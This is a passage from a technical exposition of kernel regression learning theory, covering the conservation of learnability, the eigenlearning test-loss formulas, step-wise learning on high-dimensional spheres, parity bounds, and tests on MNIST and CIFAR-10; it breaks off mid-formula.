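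The proof takes a few lines. Write the target as Σ vᵢφᵢ and the learned function as Σ v̂ᵢφᵢ. Without label noise, kernel regression is linear in the target, so v̂ = Tv for some matrix T that depends on the kernel and the training inputs but not on the target. Let Φ be the matrix with entries φᵢ(xⱼ) and Λ the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. The kernel matrix is then K = ΦᵀΛΦ, and

T = ΛΦ(K + δI)⁻¹Φᵀ.

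If the target is φᵢ, the learned coefficient of φᵢ is Tᵢᵢ, so the sum of the learnabilities is the trace of T. Moving factors cyclically does not change a trace, which gives

Σᵢ Tᵢᵢ = Tr[ΦᵀΛΦ(K + δI)⁻¹] = Tr[K(K + δI)⁻¹].

At δ = 0 this is the trace of the n × n identity matrix, which is n. With a ridge, each eigenvalue μ of K contributes μ/(μ + δ), which is less than 1, so the trace is less than n. The trace is the same in every orthonormal basis, so the law holds for any such basis, not only the eigenfunctions. The proof uses no approximations, and the law holds for each training set separately.

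It follows that no kernel does well on every target. This resembles the classic "no free lunch" theorem, under which every learning algorithm performs at chance level when averaged over all possible target functions. But the set of all functions is so large that this average is a poor guide to any realistic task, whereas the conservation law needs only one basis. Simon and colleagues also prove that raising one eigenvalue while the others stay fixed can only increase the learnability of its own eigenfunction and decrease that of the others. Adding a training point never lowers the learnability of any eigenfunction.

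### The four formulas

The conservation law fixes the total but not how it divides among the modes. For that, and for the test loss, there are four formulas, which describe averages over random training sets:

n = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

E₀ = n/(n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²)

test loss = E₀ (Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + ε²)

The first equation has a single positive solution κ, which is easy to find numerically. Substituting κ then gives the other three lines. Test loss means the mean squared error, without the factor ½, and ε² is the variance of random noise in the labels. The formula applies to test labels with the same noise, so we subtract ε² to get the error against the clean target.

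κ is the effective regularization. A mode's learnability is near 1 when λᵢ is far above κ, 1/2 when λᵢ = κ, and near 0 when λᵢ is far below κ. *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator* (Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues, 2020) therefore calls κ the signal capture threshold. As n grows, κ falls, so more eigenvalues exceed it. At δ = 0, the first equation is the conservation law with the second formula substituted into it.

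Even without a ridge, κ is positive when there are more modes than examples. With unlimited data and a ridge of κ per example, kernel regression would multiply each coefficient by exactly λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ). A finite training set therefore acts on average like an additional ridge, which comes from the modes with small eigenvalues because there are too many of them for the data to determine.

The formulas also quantify spectral bias as the training set grows. Differentiating Lᵢ shows that if a little more data lowers κ by 1%, the unlearned fraction 1 − Lᵢ falls by Lᵢ%. That is 0.9% for a mode that is 90% learned and 0.1% for one that is 10% learned. In absolute terms, a new example raises Lᵢ most for modes near Lᵢ = ½, because little remains to be learned in the well-learned modes.

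We can apply this to the circle, where a ReLU network with biases has eigenvalues proportional to 1/k² and two modes for each frequency k. If n is large and there is no ridge, replacing the sum in the first equation by an integral gives

Lₖ ≈ 1/(1 + (πk/n)²).

The half-learned frequency is then n/π, or about 64 for 200 random points. The number of examples needed to learn a wave of frequency k grows in proportion to k, while the training time grows as k², so the two kinds of spectral bias rank the waves in the same order but differ in strength.

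Learning parity, the product of d input signs, takes far more data. When d is odd, Yang and Salman's ordering of the eigenvalues implies that no odd-degree eigenfunction has a smaller eigenvalue than parity. There are 2^(d−1) odd-degree eigenfunctions, so parity's share L of the n units is at most n/2^(d−1). Simon and colleagues combine this with a lower bound of (1 − L)² on the loss for a target of unit size. For d = 21, a loss below 0.25 requires at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible inputs. The result holds for every rotation-invariant kernel, including the NTK of any fully connected network.

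The factor E₀ measures overfitting. If the labels are pure noise of variance 1, the test loss is E₀, whereas always predicting zero would give a loss of 1. E₀ stays close to 1 if the n units of learnability are spread thinly over many modes. It becomes very large if the first n modes are fully learned and the rest not at all, because the model then uses n coefficients to fit the noise in n labels.

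The last formula has one term for each mode of the target. Term i is all the error caused by the target's φᵢ component. Much of that error may lie along other eigenfunctions, because kernel regression can fit that component partly with those other eigenfunctions.

### Which steps are exact

The relation v̂ = Tv and the conservation law are exact, but calculating the test loss also requires the mean and variance of T over random training sets. To find these, Simon and colleagues make their main assumption, which is to treat the entries φᵢ(xⱼ) of the matrix Φ as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

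Actual eigenfunctions resemble such draws in that the average of φᵢ² is 1 and the average of φᵢφⱼ is 0 for two different modes. But they are not independent. On the circle, cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, so the value of cos θ at a point determines the value of cos 2θ there.

With Gaussian entries, the rest of the derivation needs only linear algebra and two approximations for large n. Reversing the sign of one mode's entries does not change their distribution, but it does reverse the sign of every Tᵢⱼ that links that mode to another. The off-diagonal elements of T must therefore average to zero. For the diagonal elements, a standard identity for matrix inverses separates mode i from the others and gives, at zero ridge,

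Tᵢᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κᵢ),

where κᵢ depends on the training set and on all the other modes. This step is exact too. Simon and colleagues then argue that κᵢ barely varies from one training set to another when n is large. They also argue that it is nearly the same for every mode, because adding or removing one mode among very many makes little difference. A single constant κ thus replaces all the κᵢ, and the conservation law determines its value.

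Differentiating the mean of T with respect to the eigenvalues gives its variance. This introduces E₀ and requires no further approximation. Finally, noise behaves like target power in a mode with eigenvalue zero, which kernel regression can never learn, and a ridge behaves like a tiny equal increase in all the eigenvalues.

Nobody has fully explained why the Gaussian replacement works so well, and Simon and colleagues rely mainly on experiments to support it. They trained networks with four hidden layers of 500 units on single eigenfunctions over a ring of 256 points, a hypercube and a sphere, and averaged over 30 runs. They subtracted each network's initial output, which would otherwise have added a random term. The measured learnabilities and test losses agreed well with the formulas. The formula's plot of Lᵢ against λᵢ/κ is the same S-shaped curve for every kernel and sample size, and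 the results for all three domains at n = 8 and n = 64 fell on that curve. On an eight-dimensional hypercube, the predictions remained informative down to a width of 50.

The assumption is less accurate when the inputs have few dimensions. For eigenvalues proportional to 1/k² on a circle, the formulas give E₀ = 2, so pure noise of variance ε² should produce a test loss of 2ε². With many points and no ridge, such a kernel essentially joins neighbouring points by straight lines. The squared error of the line then averages ⅔ε², and adding the noise in the test label gives 1.67ε². The predicted loss is therefore about a fifth too high, but the formula correctly predicts that the loss stays proportional to ε² however many examples there are. The constant in the half-learned frequency n/π may also be inaccurate.

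*Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (2021) makes a related Gaussian assumption for a wider class of problems, including classification, and gives examples in which the predicted and actual learning curves differ. Only tests on real data can show how well the formula works on images of digits and objects.

### Three eigenvalues and two examples

Suppose a kernel has just three eigenvalues, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and there is neither ridge nor noise. For n = 2 we need the κ that solves

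1/(1 + κ) + 0.1/(0.1 + κ) + 0.01/(0.01 + κ) = 2,

which is κ ≈ 0.029. The learnabilities are then about 0.97, 0.77 and 0.25, and E₀ is about 5.1. The table also gives the results for other values of n, with the loss for a target that consists of a single eigenfunction of unit size.

| Examples n | κ | Learnabilities | Loss, target φ₁ | Loss, target φ₂ | Loss, target φ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
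| 0 | infinite | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.75, 0.23, 0.03 | 0.17 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.029 | 0.97, 0.77, 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.26 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two examples, the predicted loss for φ₃ is 2.8, almost three times the loss from always predicting zero. Kernel regression has to fit the two labels exactly, and it does so mainly with φ₁ and φ₂, whose eigenvalues are larger. The learned function therefore contains large amounts of these two functions, which are absent from the target. The predicted variance of the learned coefficient for mode j is (test loss) × Lⱼ²/n, so these spurious components account for about 2.2 of the 2.8.

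For both φ₂ and φ₃, the first example already makes the loss worse. Simon and colleagues show that this happens for every mode with

λᵢ < Σⱼ λⱼ² / (2(Σⱼ λⱼ + δ)).

The right-hand side is 0.455 here. In any spectrum that falls towards zero, the modes far enough down will meet the condition. Experiments with both kernel regression and trained networks confirmed the initial rise.

This example shows how to use the formulas, but it is too small to test them. Their derivation assumes that removing one mode hardly matters, which is false when there are only three. We can measure the error by choosing specific eigenfunctions. Suppose there are three equally likely inputs and we train on two of them. Let φ₁ be constant, φ₂ proportional to (1, −1, 0) and φ₃ proportional to (1, 1, −2). Averaged over the three possible training sets, the exact losses are 0.0005, 0.07 and 2.8. If we swap the second and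 third functions but keep the eigenvalues in place, the losses become 0.002, 0.46 and 1.2. The formula gives 0.004, 0.26 and 2.8 both times, because the eigenvalues are the only property of the kernel it uses. The learnabilities still sum to exactly 2 for each of these training sets.

### Equal eigenvalues and noisy labels

*Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) solves a case that shows the effect of label noise. The kernel has N equal eigenvalues and no others, as in linear regression on N uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and the target lies within these N modes.

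Without a ridge, the modes share the n units equally, so for n < N each has learnability n/N and E₀ = 1/(1 − n/N). For a target of unit size the formula becomes

test loss = (1 − n/N) + ε²/(1 − n/N).

The first term is the part of the target that is still missing, and it falls in a straight line to zero. The second is the contribution of the noise, and it grows without limit as n approaches N. Beyond n = N, every mode is fully learned and only the noise matters, with

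test loss = ε² n/(n − N).

The next table gives the values of these expressions for N = 100. The last column is for eigenvalues that add up to 1 and a ridge of δ = 0.1.

| Examples n | No noise, no ridge | ε² = 0.1, no ridge | ε² = 0.1, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.42 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 10.0 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0 | infinite | 0.37 |
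| 110 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

In the middle column the loss falls until n is about 68, rises to a peak at n = 100 and then falls again. With 90 examples the model does no better than with none. At the peak, n = N, so there are as many labels as coefficients, and the only function that fits the data must reproduce all the noise. Some combinations of the coefficients barely affect the outputs at the training points, so they have to become very large to match small errors in the labels. With more examples than coefficients, an exact fit is no longer possible, and the least-squares solution averages the noise out. Researchers call this pattern double descent because the loss falls twice.

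A ridge removes the peak by penalizing large coefficients. Canatar and colleagues show that when the target has unit size and the eigenvalues sum to 1, the best ridge in this model is δ = ε² for every n. A smaller ridge lets more noise than necessary into the fit, while a larger one suppresses noise but slows the learning of the target, so the model needs more examples to reach the same loss.

Their simulations with N = 800 matched the predicted curves. But the simulated features were independent Gaussian variables, so the match supports the large-n approximations without testing the Gaussian assumption.

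Two further results also apply to other kernels. Any part of the target that lies in modes with eigenvalue zero acts as noise, so Canatar and colleagues find peaks even when the labels are noiseless. If the eigenvalues decline gradually instead of stopping at N, the small ones act as a ridge and lower the peak. A sharp drop in the spectrum near the n-th eigenvalue makes E₀ large.

### Origins in Gaussian-process regression

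The formula for test loss is older than the NTK and comes from the study of Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. If we treat the target as a draw from a Gaussian process with the kernel as its covariance, the best prediction from noisy data is kernel regression with a ridge equal to the noise variance.

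Peter Sollich published a first approximation to the learning curve of this method in 1999. The full account is in Sollich and Halees, in *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression* (2002). They ask how one additional example changes the matrix that determines the error. The change is a fraction whose average is hard to compute, so they average its numerator and denominator separately and treat n as a continuous variable. The result is an equation for the expected error e against the clean target,

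e = Σᵢ 1/(1/λᵢ + n/(σ² + e)),

where σ² is the noise variance. If we set δ = σ² and κ = (σ² + e)/n, this turns into the first of the four formulas. The product nκ is then the expected test loss including noise, provided the target really is a draw from the assumed distribution.

In simulations with up to 300 examples, this approximation was closer to the true curve than any of the bounds then available. It was more accurate for uniformly distributed inputs than for Gaussian ones. According to the review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), Sollich at first suspected that this approximation and a cruder one were lower and upper bounds. Sollich and Halees disproved this with a four-dimensional example in which the true curve fell below the supposed lower bound. They also used a solvable example to show that the eigenvalues alone cannot determine the learning curve exactly, as the three-input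 example above also illustrates.

Sollich's *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models* (2001) dropped the convenient restriction that the target is drawn from the process the kernel assumes. It gave the first general version of the test-loss formula, which allows the target to have a different spectrum and noise level. An independent calculation showed that the formula becomes exact for certain inputs in the limit of many dimensions, where the learning curve falls in steps. Sollich also found that a learning curve can have any number of overfitting peaks if the model assumes much less noise than there is.

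Three papers applied the result to neural networks in 2020. Bordelon and colleagues connected it to the NTK and split the error by mode. They derived the formula with both Sollich's method and the replica method, and the two answers agreed. The replica method is a technique from statistical physics for averaging over random data, and it is effective but not rigorous. Canatar and colleagues used it to include label noise. Their κ is n times the κ used here, so they write the learnability as nλᵢ/(nλᵢ + κ). Their test loss leaves out the noise in the test labels.

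Jacot and colleagues took a third route, through the theory of random matrices. They state the Gaussian assumption openly and, given that assumption, prove bounds on the error of their approximations to the mean and variance of the learned function. The bounds require a positive ridge and become useless as it goes to zero, which is the case that describes a network trained to convergence. Their paper also removes a practical obstacle. The four formulas require the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients, which are unknown for most real problems. Jacot and colleagues estimate the test loss from the training data alone, as

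n · yᵀ(K + δI)⁻²y / (Tr[(K + δI)⁻¹])²,

where y is the list of training labels. The estimate relies on the fact that the ratio of test loss to training loss is approximately (nκ/δ)², whatever the target. The kernel matrix reveals κ, and the training loss supplies the rest.

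## Polynomials on a high-dimensional sphere and test loss that falls in steps

On the circle, each frequency from 1 upwards has only two eigenfunctions, so kernel regression learns a few more at a time as the training set grows. On a sphere in many dimensions, thousands of eigenfunctions can share one eigenvalue. Kernel regression learns all of them at about the same training set size, so the test loss falls in steps.

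Let the inputs be vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, spread evenly over all directions. This setting partly resembles real data, since standardized data in high dimensions often lie close to a thin spherical shell, as *Learning Curves and Prediction Persistence to Under-Regularization of Spectral Algorithms* (2026) notes. The rotation argument from the circle still applies, so the NTK of a fully connected network depends only on the inner product t = x · x′. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) describes such kernels by their power series in t, whose coefficients must be nonnegative for the kernel to be valid in every dimension.

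### Eigenfunctions in groups

The eigenfunctions are again the spherical harmonics. A harmonic of degree k is a polynomial of degree k in the coordinates that is orthogonal to every polynomial of lower degree, so the product of the two averages to zero over the sphere. The d coordinates have degree 1. Degree 2 contains the d(d − 1)/2 products of two different coordinates and the squares xᵢ² minus their average. Because the squares add up to 1 on the sphere, these centered squares add up to zero, and only d − 1 of them are independent. For d = 30, there are 435 + 29 = 464 independent harmonics of degree 2.

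The general count is

N(d,k) = [(2k + d − 2)/k] × C(k + d − 3, k − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For large d it is close to dᵏ/k!. In 30 dimensions, degrees 1 to 4 have 30, 464, 4,930 and 40,455 harmonics.

A rotation can turn the function x₁ into x₂ without changing the kernel, so the two must have the same eigenvalue. The same reasoning gives all harmonics of degree k a common eigenvalue λₖ. To see how large it is, note that the eigenvalues of all modes together add up to K(x, x), which is the same at every point of the sphere:

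K(x, x) = Σₖ sₖ, with sₖ = N(d,k) λₖ.

With the usual scaling, K(x, x) does not grow with d, so λₖ is at most of order 1/N(d,k). For large d, sₖ approaches the coefficient of tᵏ in the kernel's power series, so λₖ is of order 1/N(d,k) unless that coefficient is zero. Bordelon and colleagues checked this numerically for a ten-layer NTK and found that sₖ stayed nearly constant as the dimension rose.

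The kernel derived for the circle, with one trained hidden layer and biases, is the same function of the angle in any dimension. For large d, about 41% of K(x, x) comes from degree 1, 16% from degree 2, and just under 3% from each of degrees 3 and 4.

### Why the loss falls in steps

Grouping the modes by degree turns the equation for the effective regularization κ into

n = Σₖ N(d,k) λₖ/(λₖ + κ) + δ/κ.

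Suppose that n is much larger than N(d,l) and much smaller than N(d,l+1), and guess that κ lies in the gap between λₗ and λₗ₊₁. All modes up to degree l then have a learnability near 1. Together they use up roughly N(d,l) of the n units of learnability, which is a small part of the total. For each higher degree, λₖ/(λₖ + κ) is close to λₖ/κ, so the whole group uses sₖ/κ units. If T is the sum of sₖ over all degrees above l, then

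n ≈ (T + δ)/κ, or κ ≈ (T + δ)/n.

Since T is of order one, κ is of order 1/n as long as the ridge is no larger than that. This lies between 1/N(d,l+1) and 1/N(d,l), as guessed.

Most of the n units therefore go to the higher degrees, but those degrees contain so many modes that each mode remains almost unlearned. Because the units are spread over so many modes, the overfitting factor E₀ also stays close to 1. The test loss is then the target's power in degrees above l, plus the label noise. It stays at this level until n becomes comparable to N(d,l+1), when the model starts to learn the modes of degree l+1.

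*Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) states this as a theorem that does not need the Gaussian assumption behind the four formulas. If n lies between dˡ and dˡ⁺¹ and differs from both by at least a small fixed power of d, kernel regression learns only the best degree-l polynomial approximation to the target, up to an error that vanishes as d grows. With d^1.99 examples, for instance, it learns only the linear part of the target. No kernel that depends only on x · x′ can do better. Without a ridge, the learned function is a smooth polynomial plus narrow spikes at the training points. The spikes make it fit every noisy label but add almost nothing to the average error. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) calls the restriction to low degrees the "polynomial approximation barrier".

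The theorem covers the NTK of fully connected networks of any depth, provided no degree has a zero coefficient. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases fails this condition and, as on the circle, cannot learn odd degrees from 3 upwards.

The steps are flatter when d is larger. There are about d/(k + 1) times as many harmonics of degree k + 1 as of degree k. In 1,000 dimensions, degree 2 has 500 times as many harmonics as degree 1, which leaves a long plateau between them. In 30 dimensions, the first three ratios are only 15, 11 and 8, so one group is still being learned when the next begins.

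### The shape of a single step

Now let n be comparable to the size of one group, n = αN(d,l). The lower degrees use a negligible share of the units. Dividing the equation for κ by N(d,l) and writing L for the learnability of degree l gives

α = L + rL/(1 − L), with r = (T + δ)/sₗ.

The shape of the step thus depends only on r, which is the sum of the ridge and the kernel's weight in the unlearned degrees, divided by the kernel's weight in the degree being learned. The next table gives the predicted test loss for a noiseless target of unit size made up only of degree-l harmonics.

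| Examples divided by N(d,l) | Loss, r = 0 | Loss, r = 1 | Loss, r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

With r = 0, this reduces to the model with equal eigenvalues, where the loss falls linearly and reaches zero at exactly n = N(d,l). With positive r, the loss approaches zero gradually, falling as r²/α² for large α, the rate that Bordelon and colleagues derived.

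The table also shows the effect of a ridge, because δ enters only through r. If r is 1 without a ridge, a ridge of δ = 4sₗ raises it to 5. Reducing the loss to 0.2 then takes about 7N(d,l) examples instead of 2N(d,l). The loss starts to fall later and falls over a wider range of n, so in moderate dimensions the decline overlaps with the next step.

For the one-hidden-layer kernel in high dimensions, r is about 0.8 for degree 1 and 1.1 for degree 2, but 5.8 for degree 3 and 4.8 for degree 4. A target made only of degree-4 harmonics in 30 dimensions should therefore roughly follow the last column. Its loss would still be about 75% of the initial value at 40,455 examples, and nearly 30% at 200,000. These figures are rough, partly because the kernel would have begun to learn the 273,296 degree-5 harmonics by 200,000 examples.

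A typical quartic polynomial is easier to learn than that at first. The function x₁⁴, for example, is not orthogonal to polynomials of lower degree, and in 30 dimensions 79% of its variance lies in degree 2. A few thousand examples are enough to remove most of this part from the loss. The remaining fifth is pure degree 4, and it hardly shrinks until there are tens of thousands of examples. Someone who extrapolated from the early drop in the loss would badly underestimate the data needed to learn the whole function.

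Canatar and colleagues show that the loss within each step follows the equal-eigenvalue model with N(d,l) modes. The target's power in higher degrees acts as additional label noise, and the kernel's weight in those degrees acts as an additional ridge. With noisy labels, a learning curve can therefore have one double-descent peak per step. The peaks are large only if r is small. At r = 1, the factor E₀ has a maximum of 1.21 at n = 2N(d,l), so noise is amplified by at most about a fifth.

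According to Canatar and colleagues, deeper ReLU networks have eigenvalues that decay more slowly, and thus a larger r at low degrees. This makes them less prone to peaks but slower to complete a step. Depth does not change where the steps are. *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime* (2022) rigorously derives the loss within a step in the limit of large d, and *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) proves approximation guarantees that hold at finite sizes.

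### How closely trained networks follow the steps

Bordelon and colleagues first tested the formula on kernel regression itself. Their target was a sum of kernel functions K(x, zⱼ) centred on random points zⱼ, with random signs. This let them calculate the error in each degree exactly from the fitted coefficients and compare it with the theory. For the NTK of a four-layer ReLU network without biases, the error in each degree, averaged over 50 trials, began to fall when n reached about N(d,k). Raising the dimension moved the drop for degree 1 to larger n, and the errors fell at the predicted rate of 1/α². For a ten-layer NTK, a larger ridge delayed the start of learning.

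The blurring was easiest to see with a different kernel, a very wide Gaussian, on normally distributed inputs in 20 dimensions. The total loss dropped sharply near n = 20 and n = 210, the sizes of the first two groups for that kernel, and a sufficiently large ridge removed both drops.

They then trained actual networks by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a random part of the training set. Each target contained harmonics of a single degree. A two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units in 30 dimensions needed more data for each higher degree, as predicted. A four-layer network with 500 units per layer learned the degree-2 target only with more than 200 examples and made no progress on degree 4. For both networks, the measured test losses matched the theoretical curves, as did the losses of regression with the corresponding NTK.

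Another test used a random two-layer ReLU network, called the teacher, as the target function. The teacher contains harmonics of many degrees. The trained network had 8,000 hidden units, and the inputs had 25 dimensions. The total test loss again followed the theory.

Bordelon and colleagues call the agreement perfect for the single-degree targets and excellent for the teacher. They judge this from plots, with 25 trials per point, and report no numerical error. The training sets for the single-degree targets had at most 500 examples, barely more than the 464 harmonics of degree 2 in 30 dimensions. So the experiments confirm that networks learn degree 1 and start to learn degree 2 when the theory predicts, but for degree 4 they confirm only that networks don't learn it earlier than predicted.

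Some of the plotted curves rise at first. Simon and colleagues' condition for an initial rise explains this, as does the shape of the steps. While the network is learning degree 1 or 2, E₀ is above 1, so the loss on a target of higher degree, which is about E₀ times the target's power, exceeds that power.

The training errors also showed spectral bias in how fast the networks learned. With 500 examples, networks with 500 units per layer reduced the training error quickly for low-degree targets but much more slowly for targets of degree 4 or higher. With so few examples, the fit to a degree-4 target is also useless for predicting new inputs.

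### What a finite width changes

The agreement fails when the training set is too large for the network. Canatar and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 50,000 hidden units on a linear target in 25 dimensions, with several levels of label noise. The network matched the NTK up to a certain number of examples and then deviated from it. They attribute the deviation to the random initial weights, whose effect on the learned function no longer averages out.

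In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) examined how narrow and wide networks differ when both are lazy. They trained depth-3 networks on a degree-2 harmonic in five dimensions, with a large output multiplier to keep the kernel nearly fixed. Every step used fresh inputs, so the networks could not overfit a limited training set, and only the speed of learning mattered.

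Wider networks reached a lower loss in the same training time. Part of the gap came from the random initial weights, and averaging the outputs of many networks of the same width removed that part. But averaged narrow networks still had a higher loss than averaged wide ones. To explain this remaining gap, Vyas and colleagues averaged the empirical NTKs of each width and applied the exponential decay law to the averaged kernel. The resulting training curves matched those of the averaged networks, so the remaining gap had to come from either the eigenvalues or the target's coefficients.

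Changing the width hardly affected the eigenvalues, but it did change the target's coefficients in the eigenfunction basis. In narrow networks, more of the target lay in modes with small eigenvalues, so the cumulative power C(ρ) rose more slowly with the number of modes ρ. A narrow lazy network therefore learns more slowly because its eigenfunctions match the task less well, although the error in each mode decays about as fast as in a wide network.

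The shift may come from broken rotational symmetry. At infinite width the kernel is exactly rotation-invariant, so a degree-2 target lies entirely within one group of 14 modes that share an eigenvalue. At finite width, the random weight vectors do not cover all directions evenly, so the kernel mixes harmonics of different degrees and some of the target ends up in slower modes. But averaging over infinitely many random initializations would restore the symmetry at any width, so part of the measured shift probably reflects the limited number of networks in the average.

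The same pattern appears in image classifiers. Vyas and colleagues computed the kernels of trained 18-layer residual networks of several widths and found that the eigenvalues were nearly the same, while the match with the task improved with width. They also found that strong feature learning can reduce the effect. Anyone using the infinite-width kernel to predict how a finite network behaves therefore has to check both the eigenvalues of the finite network's kernel and how the target divides among its eigenfunctions.

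### Parity and rotation-invariant kernels

For inputs that are strings of d signs (the binary cube), the C(d,k) products of k different signs likewise share one eigenvalue. For small k, C(d,k) is again close to dᵏ/k!, so kernel regression learns products of one, two or three signs in much the same steps as on the sphere.

At high degrees the size of the group stops being a guide. Parity, the product of all d signs, is the only eigenfunction of degree d, so counting the modes that share its eigenvalue says nothing about how hard it is to learn. The bound that Simon and colleagues derived from the conservation of learnability fills this gap. In its general form, a loss below c requires at least

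n = 2^(d−1) (1 − √c)

examples. The number doubles with every additional sign. For d = 31 and a loss below 0.25 it exceeds 500 million. Such exponential growth was already known for Gaussian kernels, and the conservation law extends it to every rotation-invariant kernel.

This limit applies to the kernel, but not to every network. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that a two-layer ReLU network can learn parity perfectly if its initial hidden weights are all +1 or −1. The numbers of hidden units and training steps need only grow as a power of d. If w is a string of signs, w · x determines the number of places where w and x differ. The parity of x equals the parity of w if that number is even, and is the opposite if it is odd. Each hidden unit therefore starts with a small but usable correlation with parity, and the output weights only have to add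 these up.

In one version of the theorem, the hidden weights stay fixed and only the output weights are trained, so this is also a kernel method. The exponential bound does not apply because hidden weights of ±1 favor the coordinate axes, so the kernel is not rotation-invariant, unlike the kernel of a network with Gaussian initial weights. The conservation law still holds, but parity's share of the n units is much larger.

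With Gaussian initial weights, by contrast, Abbe and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network of polynomial size does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps. Their proof assumes gradient descent with a little random noise and a loss that rewards correlation between output and label. Training the hidden weights, which changes the kernel, does not help in that case, but it can let networks learn products of only a few signs from fewer examples than any rotation-invariant kernel needs.

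## Handwritten digits and photographs as tests of the predicted learning curves

On a circle or a sphere, symmetry determines the eigenfunctions. Nobody knows a formula for the distribution of handwritten digits, so for images we can't solve the integral equation on paper. Bordelon and colleagues get around this by treating the dataset itself as the distribution. If there are M labelled images, each has probability 1/M and the integral becomes a sum over images. The kernel then has only M eigenfunctions, and a computer can find all of them.

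### From a labelled dataset to a learning curve

The calculation has four steps.

1. Compute the kernel for every pair of images, and find the unit eigenvectors qᵢ and eigenvalues μᵢ of the resulting M × M matrix. The kernel's eigenvalues are λᵢ = μᵢ/M, and the values of φᵢ on the images are the entries of √M qᵢ.
2. Project the list of labels y onto the eigenvectors. The target coefficients are vᵢ = qᵢ · y/√M.
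3. Choose a training set size n and solve n = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ for κ.
4. Insert κ into the formulas for the learnabilities, the overfitting factor E₀ and the test loss.

The first step takes nearly all the computing time, which grows as M³. The last two steps are quick, so one diagonalization is enough to compute the whole learning curve.

For tasks with several classes, each class gets its own target, equal to 1 on images of that class and 0 on the rest. The eigenvalues, κ and E₀ are the same for all classes, so we compute them once and add up the losses of the individual classes.

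To check a prediction, we train on n images picked at random, measure the mean squared error over all M images, including the n training images, and average the result over many random picks. Without a ridge, the error on the training images is zero, so training on half the dataset gives a measured loss half as large as the loss on unseen images alone.

The earlier example with three equally likely inputs used this procedure with M = 3, and the formula was very inaccurate there. Bordelon and colleagues used 8,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the NTK of a three-layer network. They measured the test loss of kernel regression and of a trained network, and report that both agreed perfectly with the theory. As with the spherical harmonics, they judge this from a plot and give no numerical error. When they grouped the kernel's modes by eigenvalue, the error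 fell faster with n in the groups with larger eigenvalues.

### Task-model alignment

The formula also helps explain why one task needs more data than another. Canatar and colleagues used the NTK of a two-layer network to compare two MNIST tasks, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. The loss fell much faster for 0s and 1s, as the theory predicted. The eigenvalues were nearly the same for both pairs of digits, so the difference came from the target coefficients.

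To compare targets, Canatar and colleagues use the cumulative power

C(ρ) = Σᵢ≤ρ vᵢ² / Σᵢ vᵢ²,

which is the share of the target's power in the first ρ modes. They call this measure task-model alignment. A curve that rises quickly towards 1 means that the kernel's top eigenfunctions account for most of the target. For 0s and 1s, C(ρ) rose faster than for 8s and 9s.

If two targets have the same eigenvalues and no noise, the one with the higher C(ρ) at every ρ has a lower predicted loss relative to its total power for every n. In the test-loss formula, this relative loss is E₀ times an average of the factors (1 − Lᵢ)², weighted by the power in each mode. These factors grow as the eigenvalues get smaller, so moving power to earlier modes lowers the average. For the earlier kernel with eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and two training examples, a target with 90% of its power in the first mode and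 10% in the second has a predicted loss of 0.03. Swapping the two shares raises the predicted loss to 0.24.

Canatar and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared MNIST with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used a Gaussian kernel, which falls off as a bell curve with the distance between two images. The eigenvalues were similar for the two datasets, but the cumulative power was very different, and the theory matched both learning curves.

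They then added noise of variance 0.5 to the labels. Test loss on both datasets rose to a peak before it fell, and the theory predicted this too. To find the cause, they split the loss into bias (the error of the average learned function) and variance (the scatter of the learned functions around that average). The bias fell steadily, so the whole peak came from the variance.

In the formula, noise of variance ε² adds ε²(E₀ − 1) to the loss measured against clean labels. This part of the loss therefore rises and falls with the overfitting factor E₀, as in the earlier example of double descent.

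### Predicting test loss from the training set

The procedure needs the label of every image in the dataset, including the images on which it predicts the error. Anyone who has those labels can train the model and measure the loss directly, so the experiments are good tests of the theory but not forecasts.

Using a finite dataset in place of the true distribution also distorts the small eigenvalues. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, computed one kernel's spectrum from different numbers of photographs and found that it converged slowly. A trend fitted to the eigenvalues from a single sample may not hold for the full distribution.

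One reply is to estimate the test loss from the training examples alone. The estimator that Jacot and colleagues derived from the theory does this for the training set at hand. It is the same formula as generalized cross-validation, which Craven and Wahba introduced in 1978, and we can write it as

estimated test loss = training loss / (average over j of δ/(μⱼ + δ))²,

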